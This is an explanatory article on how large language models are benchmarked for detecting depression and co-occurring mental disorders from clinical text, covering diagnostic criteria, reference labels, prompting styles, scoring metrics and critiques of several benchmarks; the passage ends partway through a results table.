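# How reliably large language models detect depression and several mental disorders at once from clinical text, and where prompting falls short

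## How a language model is asked to find a disorder in text, and how its answers are scored

Major depression is a mental disorder in which low mood or a loss of interest lasts for weeks and interferes with daily life. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* (Köse, Petzold and colleagues, 2025) cites a World Health Organization estimate that it affects about 280 million people. No laboratory test detects it, so a clinician talks with the person, observes their behavior, and compares the findings with written criteria.

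Much of the evidence of mental disorders is language, so researchers have started giving it to large language models. These programs learn from enormous amounts of text to continue a passage, which lets them answer questions about a transcript or a patient record. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* (Lokadjaja, Kho and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 studies of such models published between January 2023 and October 2025. Thirty-one dealt with diagnosis, and depression was the most common target. Only 13 of the 41 checked a model against clinicians' assessments of real patients. Most of the others relied on exam questions, written case descriptions or social media posts.

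The meaning of a claim like "the model detected depression with 84% accuracy" depends on what the researchers counted as depression, what text they gave the model, how they worded the question and how they scored the answers.

### The criteria for major depression

The standard definition comes from the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook, now in its fifth edition. As *Towards automatic text-based estimation of depression through symptom prediction* sets them out, the nine symptoms are:

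1. depressed mood
2. markedly less interest or pleasure in activities
3. a change in weight or appetite
4. sleeping too little or too much
5. visible agitation or slowing down
6. fatigue
7. feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt
8. trouble thinking or concentrating
9. recurrent thoughts of death or suicide

The person must have had at least five of these symptoms nearly every day during the same two weeks, and one of the five must be depressed mood or loss of interest. UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024), which reprints the official wording, adds that the symptoms must mark a change from how the person functioned before, and that symptoms clearly due to another medical condition do not count. *Child and Adolescent Depression*, a review of the field, states that the symptoms must also cause significant distress or impairment, for instance at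 work or with other people. A past manic episode rules out the diagnosis and points to bipolar disorder instead.

The rule can be satisfied by 227 combinations of symptoms, and two people with major depression may have only one symptom in common. The rule also depends on facts that even a transcript full of sadness may leave out, such as how long the sadness has lasted, whether the person is still working, and whether they have a thyroid problem.

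### Where the "right answer" comes from

Studies grade a model's answers against a reference label, the diagnosis or score they treat as correct. There are several kinds of reference label, and they disagree considerably.

The cheapest way to assess someone for depression is a questionnaire. The PHQ-9 lists nine symptoms, and the person marks how often each has been a problem over the past fortnight. An answer of "not at all" scores 0 and "nearly every day" scores 3, so totals range from 0 to 27. The PHQ-8 leaves out the question about thoughts of death. On both, a score of 10 or more is the usual sign of probable depression. But nobody asks follow-up questions, so neither score accounts for impairment or for other illnesses that produce the same symptoms. The cutoff was also set to catch cases for a closer look, so it tends to include people who turn out not to have depression.

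The Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID) comes closest to applying the criteria themselves. A trained interviewer goes through them one by one, rephrasing questions or pressing for detail where needed, and judges whether each symptom counts. *Psychometric properties of Structured Clinical Interview for DSM‐5 Disorders‐Clinician Version (SCID‐5‐CV)* reports that the interview takes 45 to 90 minutes, which partly explains why so few large datasets use it.

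*Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence* (Levis, Benedetti and colleagues, 2020) pooled 44 studies in which 9,242 people had both filled in the PHQ-9 and gone through a SCID, a structured diagnostic interview. In total, 24.6% were depressed according to the questionnaire and 12.1% according to the interview. Raising the questionnaire's cutoff to 14 brought the two averages close together, but in any new study the figures could still differ by about 14 percentage points in either direction.

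Two methods of identifying depression can produce similar totals but pick out different people. In a sample of 4,483 German adults, *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* compared a stricter way of scoring the questionnaire with a fully scripted interview. The questionnaire identified 2.7% of the sample as cases and the interview 3.9%, but only 1.5% were cases on both.

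A clinician's chart entry records what a doctor noticed, thought worth naming and entered as a code. *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?* (Tonge and Adams, 2026) examined the records of 644,387 adults from a network of American community clinics. While 43% had scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, only 19% had a depression code. Even among people who scored 26 or 27, at the top of the scale, only 44.5% had one. In *Identification of Postpartum Depression in Electronic Health Records*, diagnosis codes alone caught 65.4% of the postpartum depression cases that reviewers found by reading the full record. A model that correctly spots depression in a patient's notes may therefore be marked wrong because nobody entered the code.

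Some studies have a panel of experts decide the correct label. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026), three specialist trainers agreed on 100 symptom ratings for each of three acted interviews. Then 108 practising clinicians, most of them early in their careers, rated the same recordings. Pairs of clinicians gave the same rating only 65.4% of the time, which is a useful comparison when a model falls short of perfect agreement.

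Depression datasets use different kinds of labels. *Large Language Models for Depression Detection* (Dai, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of datasets with labels from the PHQ-8, the PHQ-9, the Beck and Hamilton depression scales, and DSM diagnoses. The table lists the labels for DAIC-WOZ, a widely used set of English interviews, as PHQ-9 scores, but they are PHQ-8 scores.

### More than one disorder at a time

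Comorbidity means having two or more disorders at once, and it is common in people with depression. Walther, Vogelgesang and colleagues (2025), in *Depressive and anxiety symptoms among adults in Germany*, surveyed 27,102 adults in 2024. On questionnaires with a cutoff of 10, 21.9% had depressive symptoms, 14.3% had anxiety symptoms and 11.1% had both. About half of those with depressive symptoms therefore also had anxiety symptoms, and more than three quarters of those with anxiety symptoms also had depressive symptoms. Questionnaire scores have the weakness already described, but interviews also find plenty of overlap. *Prevalence of Comorbid Postpartum Depression and Anxiety in Birthing Parents* reports that, in studies of new parents seeking treatment for postpartum depression, about 70% of those with current major depression also met criteria for an anxiety disorder.

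Depression and anxiety occur together partly for biological reasons. *Development and Validation of a Prediction Model for Co-Occurring Moderate-to-Severe Anxiety Symptoms* points to a shared genetic predisposition, and also describes depression as a risk factor for anxiety. The diagnostic criteria for major depression and generalised anxiety disorder also overlap, since both include poor sleep, fatigue and trouble concentrating, so a person who meets one set will often meet part of the other.

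The labels for these other disorders are also not especially reliable. In *Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis*, Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza (2025) pooled studies of how well diagnosticians agree and found a kappa of 0.65 for anxiety disorders and 0.60 for post-traumatic stress disorder, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Putting the question to the model

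The text that a researcher gives a model is called a prompt. Suppose the case to be judged is this invented excerpt from a consultation:

> The doctor asks how things have been. "Not good," the patient says. "Three weeks now, maybe a bit more. I wake at four every morning and that's it, I'm up. I'm worn out by lunch." She has lost four kilos without trying. She has stopped going to choir: "I just don't care about it any more, and I used to live for Thursdays." At work she reads the same email five times, and last week she called in sick twice. The doctor asks whether she worries. "Oh, always. Money, my mother, the car. I've been like that since I was twenty."

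She has had five symptoms (loss of interest, early waking, fatigue, weight loss and poor concentration) for more than two weeks, and she is missing work. She never says that she is sad. Her lifelong worrying suggests generalised anxiety disorder as well. The doctor has not yet asked about an overactive thyroid, which could account for the weight loss and early waking.

An **answer-only prompt** asks for the verdict directly, with no examples and no reasoning. Many papers call this zero-shot or direct prompting.

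> Below is part of a consultation between a doctor and a patient. Does the patient have major depression? Answer "yes" or "no" and write nothing else.
>
> Consultation: (the excerpt above)
>
> Answer:

A **few-shot prompt** puts a few solved cases in front of the case to be judged.

> Below are parts of consultations between doctors and patients. For each one, decide whether the patient has major depression. Answer "yes" or "no" and write nothing else.
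>
> Consultation: A man of 52 has felt empty every day for two months. He sleeps eleven hours a night, has no appetite, calls himself a burden and cannot get to the end of a newspaper article. His wife now runs their shop alone.
>
> Answer: yes
>
> Consultation: A woman of 29 has been tearful and has slept badly since she failed an exam six days ago. She is eating normally, still goes to work and is looking forward to a trip at the weekend.
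>
> Answer: no
>
> Consultation: (the excerpt above)
>
> Answer:

The solved cases show the model what form its answer should take and hint at the researcher's threshold for saying a disorder is present, but they don't change the model permanently. They can also mislead it, because both examples above are clear-cut and the man's case opens with low mood, which the woman in the excerpt never mentions.

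A **chain-of-thought prompt** tells the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

> Below is part of a consultation between a doctor and a patient. Does the patient have major depression? Think through the case step by step and write out your reasoning. Then, on the last line, write "Answer:" followed by "yes" or "no".
>
> Consultation: (the excerpt above)

A good response would go through the symptoms, count them, check the three weeks and the sick days, and end with "yes". A clinician can check this reasoning, although a model can write a tidy argument for an answer it would have given anyway. Researchers often add the DSM criteria to this kind of prompt too. This is sensible, but if the answers improve, nobody can tell whether the reasoning or the criteria caused the improvement.

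Reasoning models complicate the comparison further. Developers train these models to reason at length before answering, whatever the prompt, so the answer-only prompt controls only what appears in the reply.

Other choices can matter as much as the prompt's wording. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. Lenz and colleagues ran each query three times and took the majority answer. They required answers in a fixed, machine-readable format, tested the models with and without written definitions of the symptoms, and allowed "not assessable" as a third option beside "present" and "absent". Without a third option, a model has to guess when the text doesn't mention a symptom.

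### Tokens and the context window

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. In English, 100 tokens are roughly 75 words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. The instructions, any solved cases, the consultation, and the model's own reasoning and answer must all fit within it.

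An hour of conversation contains perhaps 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens. The first version of ChatGPT could not process that much text at once because its context window was about 4,000 tokens. Many current models accept several hundred thousand tokens, which is enough for a single interview but not always for years of hospital notes. When the text is too long, researchers have to cut it, summarise it or feed it through in pieces, and each of these methods can lose an important detail. Even when the text fits, the model may not use all of it equally well.

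### Scoring yes-or-no answers

Take 100 invented people, of whom 20 have depression according to the reference label. A model judges a transcript from each.

| | Depressed (reference label) | Not depressed (reference label) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers "yes" | 16 true positives (TP) | 12 false positives (FP) | 28 |
| Model answers "no" | 4 false negatives (FN) | 68 true negatives (TN) | 72 |
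| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

All the usual measures come from those four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all answers that are right | (TP + TN) / all | 84/100 = 0.84 |
| Sensitivity: share of depressed people whom the model flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| Specificity: share of people without depression whom the model clears | TN / (TN + FP) | 68/80 = 0.85 |
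| Positive predictive value: share of flagged people who are depressed | TP / (TP + FP) | 16/28 = 0.57 |
| F1: harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 32/48 = 0.67 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 1,040/1,796 = 0.58 |

The accuracy of 0.84 is only slightly higher than the 0.80 that a program would score by answering "no" for everybody, which would find no cases. That program's sensitivity of 0 and specificity of 1 would make the failure clear. Many papers call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".

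A clinician acting on a flag would most want to know the positive predictive value, which is 0.57 here because 12 of the 28 flagged people do not have depression. This value depends on how common the disorder is. With the same sensitivity and specificity but only 5 depressed people in every 100, it would drop to about 0.22.

F1 leaves out the true negatives, which makes it hard to compare across studies. If half of the 100 people were depressed, a program that answered "yes" for everybody would reach an F1 of 0.67, the same as the model in the table, whose answers are useful. Papers also differ in which F1 they report. The 0.67 is the F1 for the depressed group, and the F1 for the people without depression is 0.89. The plain average of the two is 0.78, and the average weighted by group size is 0.85. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper says which of these it is.

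MCC ranges from −1 to 1 and uses all four counts. A model that answers "yes" for everyone or "no" for everyone scores 0 by convention, however many of the people are depressed. A lopsided sample inflates MCC less easily than the other measures, but fewer studies report it.

When a model answers only "yes" or "no", researchers cannot move the cutoff as they can with a questionnaire. In the estimates that Köse and colleagues use, raising the PHQ-9 cutoff from 5 to 15 lowers sensitivity from 0.94 to 0.52 and raises specificity from 0.54 to 0.94. A model with low sensitivity may be bad at recognising depression, or it may have a high threshold for answering "yes", and a single table of results is not enough to distinguish the two. Asking the model for a probability or a score avoids this problem.

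### Four different tasks

All of that scoring belongs to **yes/no detection**, the simplest of four tasks that papers tend to run together under the word "diagnosis".

In **severity grading**, the model gives a score or a severity band. The PHQ-9 bands are 0–4 (minimal), 5–9 (mild), 10–14 (moderate), 15–19 (moderately severe) and 20 or more (severe). Researchers often report the mean absolute error, the average distance in points between the model's score and the reference label. A small error can still put someone on the wrong side of the usual cutoff of 10, as when the model gives 11 for a true score of 9. A ten-point error may not, since a person with a true score of 15 stays above the cutoff if the model gives 25.

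**Choosing one disorder from a list** is a multiple-choice question that gets harder as the list gets longer. Random guessing is right 25% of the time with four equally common options and 10% of the time with ten. The format also allows only one disorder per person. The woman who gave up choir may well have two, and researchers would then have to leave her out or decide which diagnosis is the main one.

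**Naming every disorder present** drops that assumption and is much harder, because the model has to determine how many disorders there are as well as which. A study can give credit for each disorder separately or require an exact match, where an answer counts only if it names every disorder and adds none. Suppose the reference label for the woman in the excerpt is major depression with generalised anxiety disorder, and the model answers "major depression". That answer is correct as yes/no detection but wrong under exact match. As a choice from a list, it is correct only if major depression is the diagnosis the researchers kept.

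## Benchmark results on acted consultations and social media posts

*PsyEval* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, November 2023, revised June 2024) was one of the first tests of whether language models could both grade depression and name several disorders in the same person. It covered twelve models. Three were from OpenAI: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, and GPT-3.5-turbo-16k, which accepts longer texts. The other nine were small models that anyone could download, with six or seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) each. All twelve are long obsolete, so the scores are only of historical interest. Researchers still use the datasets, though, so problems with them affect newer results too.

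The benchmark also included 727 mental health questions from the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 answered 67.7% of them correctly and GPT-3.5-turbo 45.1%, while most of the small models scored within a few points of the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4 did not keep this lead on the two diagnostic tasks.

### Grading acted dialogues

The first diagnostic task used D4, a set of 1,339 acted conversations in Chinese between a doctor and a patient. Clinicians graded each dialogue for depression and for suicide risk. Jin and colleagues randomly sampled 130 dialogues, about a tenth of the set, and asked each model for both grades on a scale from 0 (no risk) to 3 (severe). Their prompt contained two solved cases and an instruction to think step by step. They tried no other prompt, so we can't tell how the solved cases or the instruction affected the scores.

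| Model | Depression grade correct | Suicide-risk grade correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.9% | 69.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 51.5% | 64.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-16k | 53.1% | 67.7% |
| Chinese-Alpaca2 (best small model) | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| MedAlpaca (worst small model) | 11.5% | 9.2% |

On depression, no small model did better than random guessing (25%). Language may explain much of this, because the dialogues are in Chinese and Jin and colleagues list six of the nine small models as English-only.

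The OpenAI models' scores are hard to interpret, partly because accuracy treats answering 2 when the correct grade is 3 as no better than answering 0. A score of 53% could reflect mostly near misses or mostly gross errors. Jin and colleagues also don't report how many of the 130 dialogues have each grade. If most of the acted patients were not suicidal, a program that always answered 0 might come close to GPT-4's 69% on suicide risk.

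D4 does have one real advantage over datasets with questionnaire labels. The clinicians graded the conversation itself, so the model and the clinicians had the same information, and a wrong answer means that the model read the conversation differently from a clinician. (Clinicians also differ among themselves, as Lenz and colleagues found.)

The patients in D4 are played by actors, so there is no real patient to interview with the SCID or test for thyroid problems, and no relative to ask how the patient is coping. The only symptoms are those the actor portrays, presumably clearly enough for a reader to notice. Jin and colleagues observe that real patients often have a mistaken idea of what is wrong with them, and that many hold back out of shame. Actors who have no illness to be ashamed of represent such patients poorly. Success on D4 therefore shows that a model can grade a conversation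 in which the symptoms are easy to see, but not how it would do with someone who says they are fine, just tired.

### Naming disorders from Reddit posts

The second task used SMHD, a set of posts by Reddit users with one or more mental health conditions and by matched control users. SMHD labels users as having a condition if they wrote that they had been diagnosed with it.

Jin and colleagues sampled 50 users for each of nine disorders, plus 50 users with several. Most users had written far more than the models could take in, so a separate program selected the 16 posts from each user that were most relevant to mental illness. In the prompt, the researchers listed the nine disorders, explained that the user might have one or a combination, and asked the model to write a thought followed by the result.

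| Users' condition (50 users each) | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-3.5-turbo-16k | ChatGLM2 (best small model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 42% | 68% | 74% | 66% |
| Anxiety | 66% | 86% | 86% | 80% |
| Bipolar disorder | 42% | 54% | 62% | 56% |
| Schizophrenia | 42% | 48% | 62% | 40% |
| Eating disorder | 30% | 62% | 68% | 56% |
| PTSD | 36% | 48% | 50% | 44% |
| Autism | 34% | 54% | 60% | 56% |
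| OCD | 30% | 60% | 66% | 44% |
| ADHD | 62% | 64% | 68% | 46% |
| Several disorders | 22% | 24% | 28% | 12% |

ChatGLM2, with about six billion parameters, had scored 20.8% on the exam questions, no better than guessing. On this task, it beat GPT-4 on seven of the nine single conditions. Better knowledge of eating disorders or OCD is unlikely to explain this, so the scores may depend on something else.

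The test set has 500 users in ten groups of 50. All of them have a disorder, because it leaves out SMHD's control users. A model that found a disorder in everyone would therefore not be penalized for false positives on healthy people. The percentages are closest to sensitivities, and there are no specificities to compare them with.

Jin and colleagues don't say how they scored answers that named the right disorder along with wrong ones. In one of their printed examples, GPT-4 names four disorders for a single user. In another, the models answer only 1 or 0 for depression, although the prompt specifies a different format. If the models were scored on 1-or-0 answers, a program that always answered 1 would have scored 100%.

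Without controls, it is also unclear how good the models were at detecting anxiety. All twelve scored higher on anxiety than on anything else. Jin and colleagues attribute the strong results on depression and anxiety to the explicit symptoms in the posts, but a model that labeled nearly everyone as anxious would produce the same pattern. *Evaluation of large language models on mental health* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behavior in newer models, which tended to answer "anxiety" when uncertain about other Reddit posts.

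For users with several disorders, Jin and colleagues conclude that all the models performed inadequately. Part of the drop is simple arithmetic. Over the nine single conditions, GPT-3.5-turbo-16k averaged 66%. If it found each of two disorders 66% of the time, independently, it would find both in about 44% of users, before any penalty for naming a disorder too many. It scored 28%, so comorbidity does seem to have cost it something extra. GPT-4 averaged 43%, which by the same reasoning gives 18%, and it scored 22%. Its result on comorbidity is about what its weak results on single disorders predict. (All this assumes that an answer had to include every disorder, which the low scores suggest. If one correct disorder had been enough, users with two should have been easier than users with one.)

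The labels also rest on people's own statements that they have a diagnosis. These people have probably seen a clinician, but the diagnosis may date from years before or after the posts. Sixteen posts about other things may contain no trace of the condition, in which case no reader could justify the label from the text. People who announce a diagnosis on Reddit also differ from those who never mention theirs and from those who were never diagnosed, whom a screening tool is meant to find. Testing on these posts can therefore show whether a model recognizes how people with known conditions write, but not whether it would detect depression in a new patient at a clinic.

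### Which gaps are larger than sampling error

With 50 users in a group, one user is worth two percentage points. The usual approximation for a 95% interval around a share *p* measured on *n* cases is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For scores near 50%, that is about ±9 points with 130 dialogues and ±14 points with 50 users. Jin and colleagues report no intervals, but the formula gives these:

| Task | Cases | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo-16k | Difference in points (95% interval) |
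|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4, depression grade | 130 | 37% (29–45) | 53% (44–62) | 16 (4 to 28) |
| D4, suicide-risk grade | 130 | 69% (61–77) | 68% (60–76) | −2 (−13 to 10) |
| Posts, depression | 50 | 42% (28–56) | 74% (62–86) | 32 (14 to 50) |
| Posts, nine single conditions pooled | 450 | 43% (38–47) | 66% (62–71) | 24 (17 to 30) |
| Posts, several disorders | 50 | 22% (11–33) | 28% (16–40) | 6 (−11 to 23) |

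GPT-4's deficit on depression holds up on both datasets, and the pooled figure clearly shows that it did worse on the posts as Jin and colleagues labelled them. The gap on several disorders does not hold up, because a difference of three users (14 against 11) is too small to rank the two models.

GPT-3.5-turbo-16k's lead over plain GPT-3.5-turbo, which Jin and colleagues credit to the longer context window, is also uncertain. The lead amounts to two dialogues on D4 and three users on the depression posts. Pooled over the nine conditions, it is about 6 points, with an interval from roughly −1 to 12.

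These intervals treat the two models as if they had judged separate samples, but both judged the same cases. That normally makes a comparison somewhat more precise, so the pooled 6-point difference might turn out to be real in a case-by-case analysis. However, the intervals account only for chance in which cases were sampled, not for variation in a model's answers from one run to the next.

### Why GPT-4 did worse

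Jin and colleagues explain GPT-4's deficit by suggesting that it extracts symptoms from the text and then infers a disorder from them. In their view, it therefore gets depression right only when the user spells the symptoms out, and it overlooks the state the person is in. They suggest that GPT-3.5 is better at picking up that state.

The paper gives one case from each task as evidence. In the first, a Reddit user labelled as depressed had lost an ex-girlfriend to drugs and used to be addicted himself. GPT-4 classified him as not depressed because, although his situation was distressing, the posts showed no persistent sadness, loss of interest, or change in sleep or appetite. Both versions of GPT-3.5 classified him as depressed, citing the losses, and the 16k version also cited his recurring dreams about the dead woman. This case fits the explanation, but it also shows that the labels can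 count a defensible answer as wrong. GPT-4's answer follows the DSM criteria, which do not include bereavement or past addiction among the nine symptoms.

In the second case, from D4, the clinicians had graded the dialogue 0 for both depression and suicide risk. GPT-4 gave 1 for each, mentioning irritation, low self-confidence and thoughts of death, while the two versions of GPT-3.5 gave 0 for each. So, unlike in the first case, GPT-4 found too much illness, although under the explanation it should find too little. GPT-3.5-turbo-16k also went through the symptoms one by one (loss of interest, fatigue, hopelessness, appetite, sleep), so GPT-4 was not the only model to check symptoms. If the patient did mention thoughts of death, a clinician might well prefer the response that brought them up.

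Two cases that err in opposite directions are too few to support a general account of how GPT-4 works. Counting how often each model graded too high and too low would have tested that account, but Jin and colleagues don't report those counts.

GPT-4 may simply have required more evidence before naming a disorder. That would explain the Reddit results, because caution can only lower the score in a test without healthy users. It doesn't explain the 16-point gap on D4, where a cautious model should do well on the patients graded 0. That gap is probably real, and its cause is unknown.

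### Newer models on the same kinds of data

Newer models appear to do much better on D4, but the two sets of results use different measures. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on D4. Six were general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025, and six had extra training for medicine or mental health. The study also tested how well the models sorted Reddit posts from the SWMH dataset into five categories.

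| Model | D4: correlation with clinicians' depression grades | SWMH: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.824 | 71% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.820 | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.795 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.791 | 72% |
| PsycoLLM (specialised) | 0.787 | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.786 | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.768 | 66% |
| Simpsybot (specialised) | 0.753 | 50% |
| SoulChat2 (specialised) | 0.716 | 56% |
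| Meditron3-8B (specialised) | 0.676 | 50% |
| MentalLLaMA (specialised) | 0.591 | 55% |
| Meditron3-70B (specialised) | 0.561 | 56% |

The D4 figures are Pearson correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely the model's grades rise and fall with the clinicians' grades. Adding the same amount to all of the model's grades doesn't change the correlation. If the clinicians graded four patients 0, 1, 2 and 3 and a model graded them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation would be 1 but the accuracy would be zero, and the model would have graded a healthy patient as having some depression.

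The scales also differ. Xiong and colleagues write that they follow PsyEval's protocol for D4, but their prompt asks for a depression grade from 0 to 5, while PsyEval's asked for 0 to 3. GPT-5.1's 0.820 is therefore not directly comparable with GPT-3.5-turbo-16k's 53%. The best current scores suggest that models are good at ranking acted patients roughly by severity. That doesn't mean they assign each patient the right severity level, which is often what matters for treatment.

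MentalLLaMA appears in both benchmarks, but in different sizes. The smaller version got 19% of the D4 grades exactly right in PsyEval, which is worse than guessing, and the larger one reached a correlation of 0.591 in *TRUSTMH-BENCH*. Model size may explain some of that difference, but some of it is probably due to the benchmarks using different measures.

Xiong and colleagues used a subset of D4 without giving its size. If it was as small as PsyEval's 130 dialogues, the eight best correlations, from 0.824 down to 0.753, would be too close to rank reliably. The two lowest-scoring models, both with extra training on medical or counselling text, would still be clearly behind. On this evidence, such training does not guarantee better grading.

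Two of the five answer choices in the SWMH prompt are names of Reddit forums rather than disorders. SuicideWatch is for people with thoughts of suicide, and offmychest is for people who want to get something off their chest. The other three choices are anxiety, bipolar and depression. A model that scores 74% is good at working out where a post belongs, which overlaps with diagnosis but is not the same task. Someone who posts on SuicideWatch may well be depressed, but the scoring would count "depression" as an error.

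Xu and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with a much larger sample. They tested 15 models on posts translated into Chinese. One test used 787 posts from the suicide forum, labelled "suicide", and 729 from a depression forum, labelled "depression". GPT-4.1 did best, with 69.5%. The smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 51.9%, the same as a program that answers "suicide" every time. The sampling error is only about 2.5 points either way, so GPT-4.1's lead over that program is certainly not due to chance, but its meaning is less certain because many people could have written their post on either forum.

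Xu and colleagues call their other test depression diagnosis. Meta's Llama 4 Scout had the best score, 77.0%, and GPT-4.1 scored 61.5%. But they describe the 1,151 posts as labeled stress (64), anxiety (503) or PTSD (584), with none labeled depression, and they don't explain which answer counted as correct. We therefore can't tell from these scores how well any of the models detects depression.

Some researchers have stopped using this kind of material. Fouda, Hassan and colleagues (2026) argue in *PsychiatryBench* that social media posts, synthetic dialogues and small collections of clinical interviews limit the clinical validity of existing tests. They instead built a benchmark of 5,188 questions from psychiatric textbooks and casebooks. Its labels are much more authoritative, but its cases are tidier because the people who wrote them up had already decided which details mattered.

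## Benchmark results on generated cases with several disorders

In PsyEval, the best model scored only 28% on Reddit users who had several disorders. Studying this weakness properly requires many patients with carefully recorded diagnoses, but privacy rules keep researchers from seeing most such records. Several teams have therefore used language models to invent patients. The researchers choose each patient's disorders in advance, so they always know the intended answer, and they can produce thousands of cases cheaply.

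### Why naming every disorder is harder than detecting one

The DSM defines generalised anxiety disorder as excessive worry about many things, on most days for at least six months, that the person finds hard to control. An adult must also have at least three of six other symptoms, which *The Neurobiological Mechanisms of Generalized Anxiety Disorder and Chronic Stress* lists as restlessness, fatigue, poor concentration, irritability, muscle tension and disturbed sleep. Major depression shares fatigue, poor concentration and disturbed sleep, so a depressed person can have three of these symptoms from depression alone. The second diagnosis then depends mostly on the worry. For the woman who gave up choir, only her lifelong worrying points specifically to anxiety.

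Clinicians find this hard too. In the field trials for the DSM's fifth edition, agreement on generalised anxiety disorder had a kappa of only 0.34, according to the same review. Researchers also disagree about which symptoms the manual contains. Forbes and colleagues extracted 628 symptoms from 202 diagnoses, but Martin, Lopez and colleagues, in *Disappearance and dissemination of sleep symptoms*, found that the sleep symptoms on that list did not match those in an earlier extraction by some of their own group.

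The DSM also has rules under which one diagnosis rules out another. For example, a past manic episode changes the diagnosis from major depression to bipolar disorder. Low mood after a stressful event counts as adjustment disorder only if it falls short of major depression. When someone has both depression and hallucinations, the clinician has to find out whether the hallucinations ever lasted two weeks or more without the low mood, which would point to schizoaffective disorder. A model therefore can't decide on each disorder separately, because one diagnosis can change whether another is correct.

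The number of possible answers also grows quickly when a patient may have several disorders. With 12 disorders to choose from, there are 12 possible answers if each patient has exactly one, 78 if a patient may have one or two (12 single disorders and 66 pairs), and 4,095 if a patient may have one or more.

Exact match is a strict way to score answers that cover several disorders because one wrong judgment makes the whole answer wrong. A model that judges 12 disorders separately, with 95% accuracy on each and independent errors, would get all 12 right for 54% of patients (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). With 23 disorders, the figure would be 31%. To get all 12 right for 95% of patients, the model would need 99.6% accuracy on each disorder.

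Errors are rarely independent, though. If they all fell on the same 5% of patients, exact match would be 95%. If no patient had more than one error, 12 × 5% = 60% of patients would have one, and exact match would be 40%.

### Generated consultations in Chinese

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Xu and colleagues who used translated Reddit posts, generated 16,000 consultations for *LingxiDiagBench* and randomly set aside 1,000 for testing models. They used the records and transcripts of 1,709 real outpatients at the Shanghai Mental Health Center to work out how often particular ages, complaints, histories and diagnoses occur, then sampled invented medical records in similar proportions. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, played a psychiatrist and interviewed a simulated patient based on each record. A final step smoothed out inconsistencies in the dialogues.

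The diagnoses come from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, and are grouped into twelve categories. Depressive episodes make up 34.8% of the cases and anxiety disorders 22.5%.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues report best results of 92.3% for telling depression from anxiety, 43.0% for recognising the two together and 28.5% for the twelve-way choice. The three tasks differ in several ways besides comorbidity, so these results do not show that comorbidity caused the drop.

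The 92.3% score comes from a test that excludes patients with both disorders or neither, so the model only has to identify which one each patient has. The percentage is consistent with 48 correct answers out of 52 patients, which would give a 95% interval of roughly 82% to 97%. It is also the highest score among 13 models, each tested with four interview strategies, so some of it is probably luck.

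The 43.0% is the model's accuracy over four answers (depression, anxiety, "mix" and "others"), not the share of patients with both disorders whom it recognised. The prompt defines "mix" as meeting the requirements for both disorders, or as not reaching the threshold for either one alone, so "mix" can be the correct answer both for someone with two full disorders and for someone with neither. The developers of DSM-5 considered a category for mixed symptoms but dropped it after field trials found the diagnosis unreliable, as *The relevance of ‘mixed anxiety and depression’ as a diagnostic category* recounts.

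The prompt for the twelve-way choice allows one or two codes, so no answer can be complete for a patient with three disorders. The scores behave as if only exact matches count. When Qwen3-8B read finished dialogues, its top-ranked diagnosis was right for 45.9% of patients, but its accuracy was 1.2%, as would happen if it almost always added a second code.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues call their prompts zero-shot, but the diagnostic prompts tell the model to think step by step, which makes them chain-of-thought prompts. The study didn't include an answer-only version of the same task, so its results can't show whether the reasoning helped.

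### Reading a consultation and conducting one

All three headline scores come from tests in which the model questioned a simulated patient, played by Qwen3-32B, and then gave a diagnosis. In the other half of the benchmark, models read 1,000 finished dialogues, and the best scores were 85.4% on the two-way task, 47.9% on the four-way task and 40.9% on the twelve-way task.

Both halves of the table cover the same models. In the guided interviews, the model followed a five-phase plan based on American Psychiatric Association guidance and looked up diagnostic guidelines for the three most likely disorders.

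| Model | Four-way, reading | Four-way, free interview | Four-way, guided interview | Twelve-way, reading | Twelve-way, free interview | Twelve-way, guided interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 47.0% | 34.0% | 43.0% | 35.1% | 25.5% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.4% | 27.5% | 35.5% | 39.5% | 21.5% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 43.4% | 27.5% | 32.5% | 40.9% | 25.0% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.1% | 35.5% | 34.5% | 32.3% | 23.5% | 23.0% |
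| Qwen3-32B | 43.8% | 28.0% | 35.5% | 24.1% | 19.5% | 21.0% |

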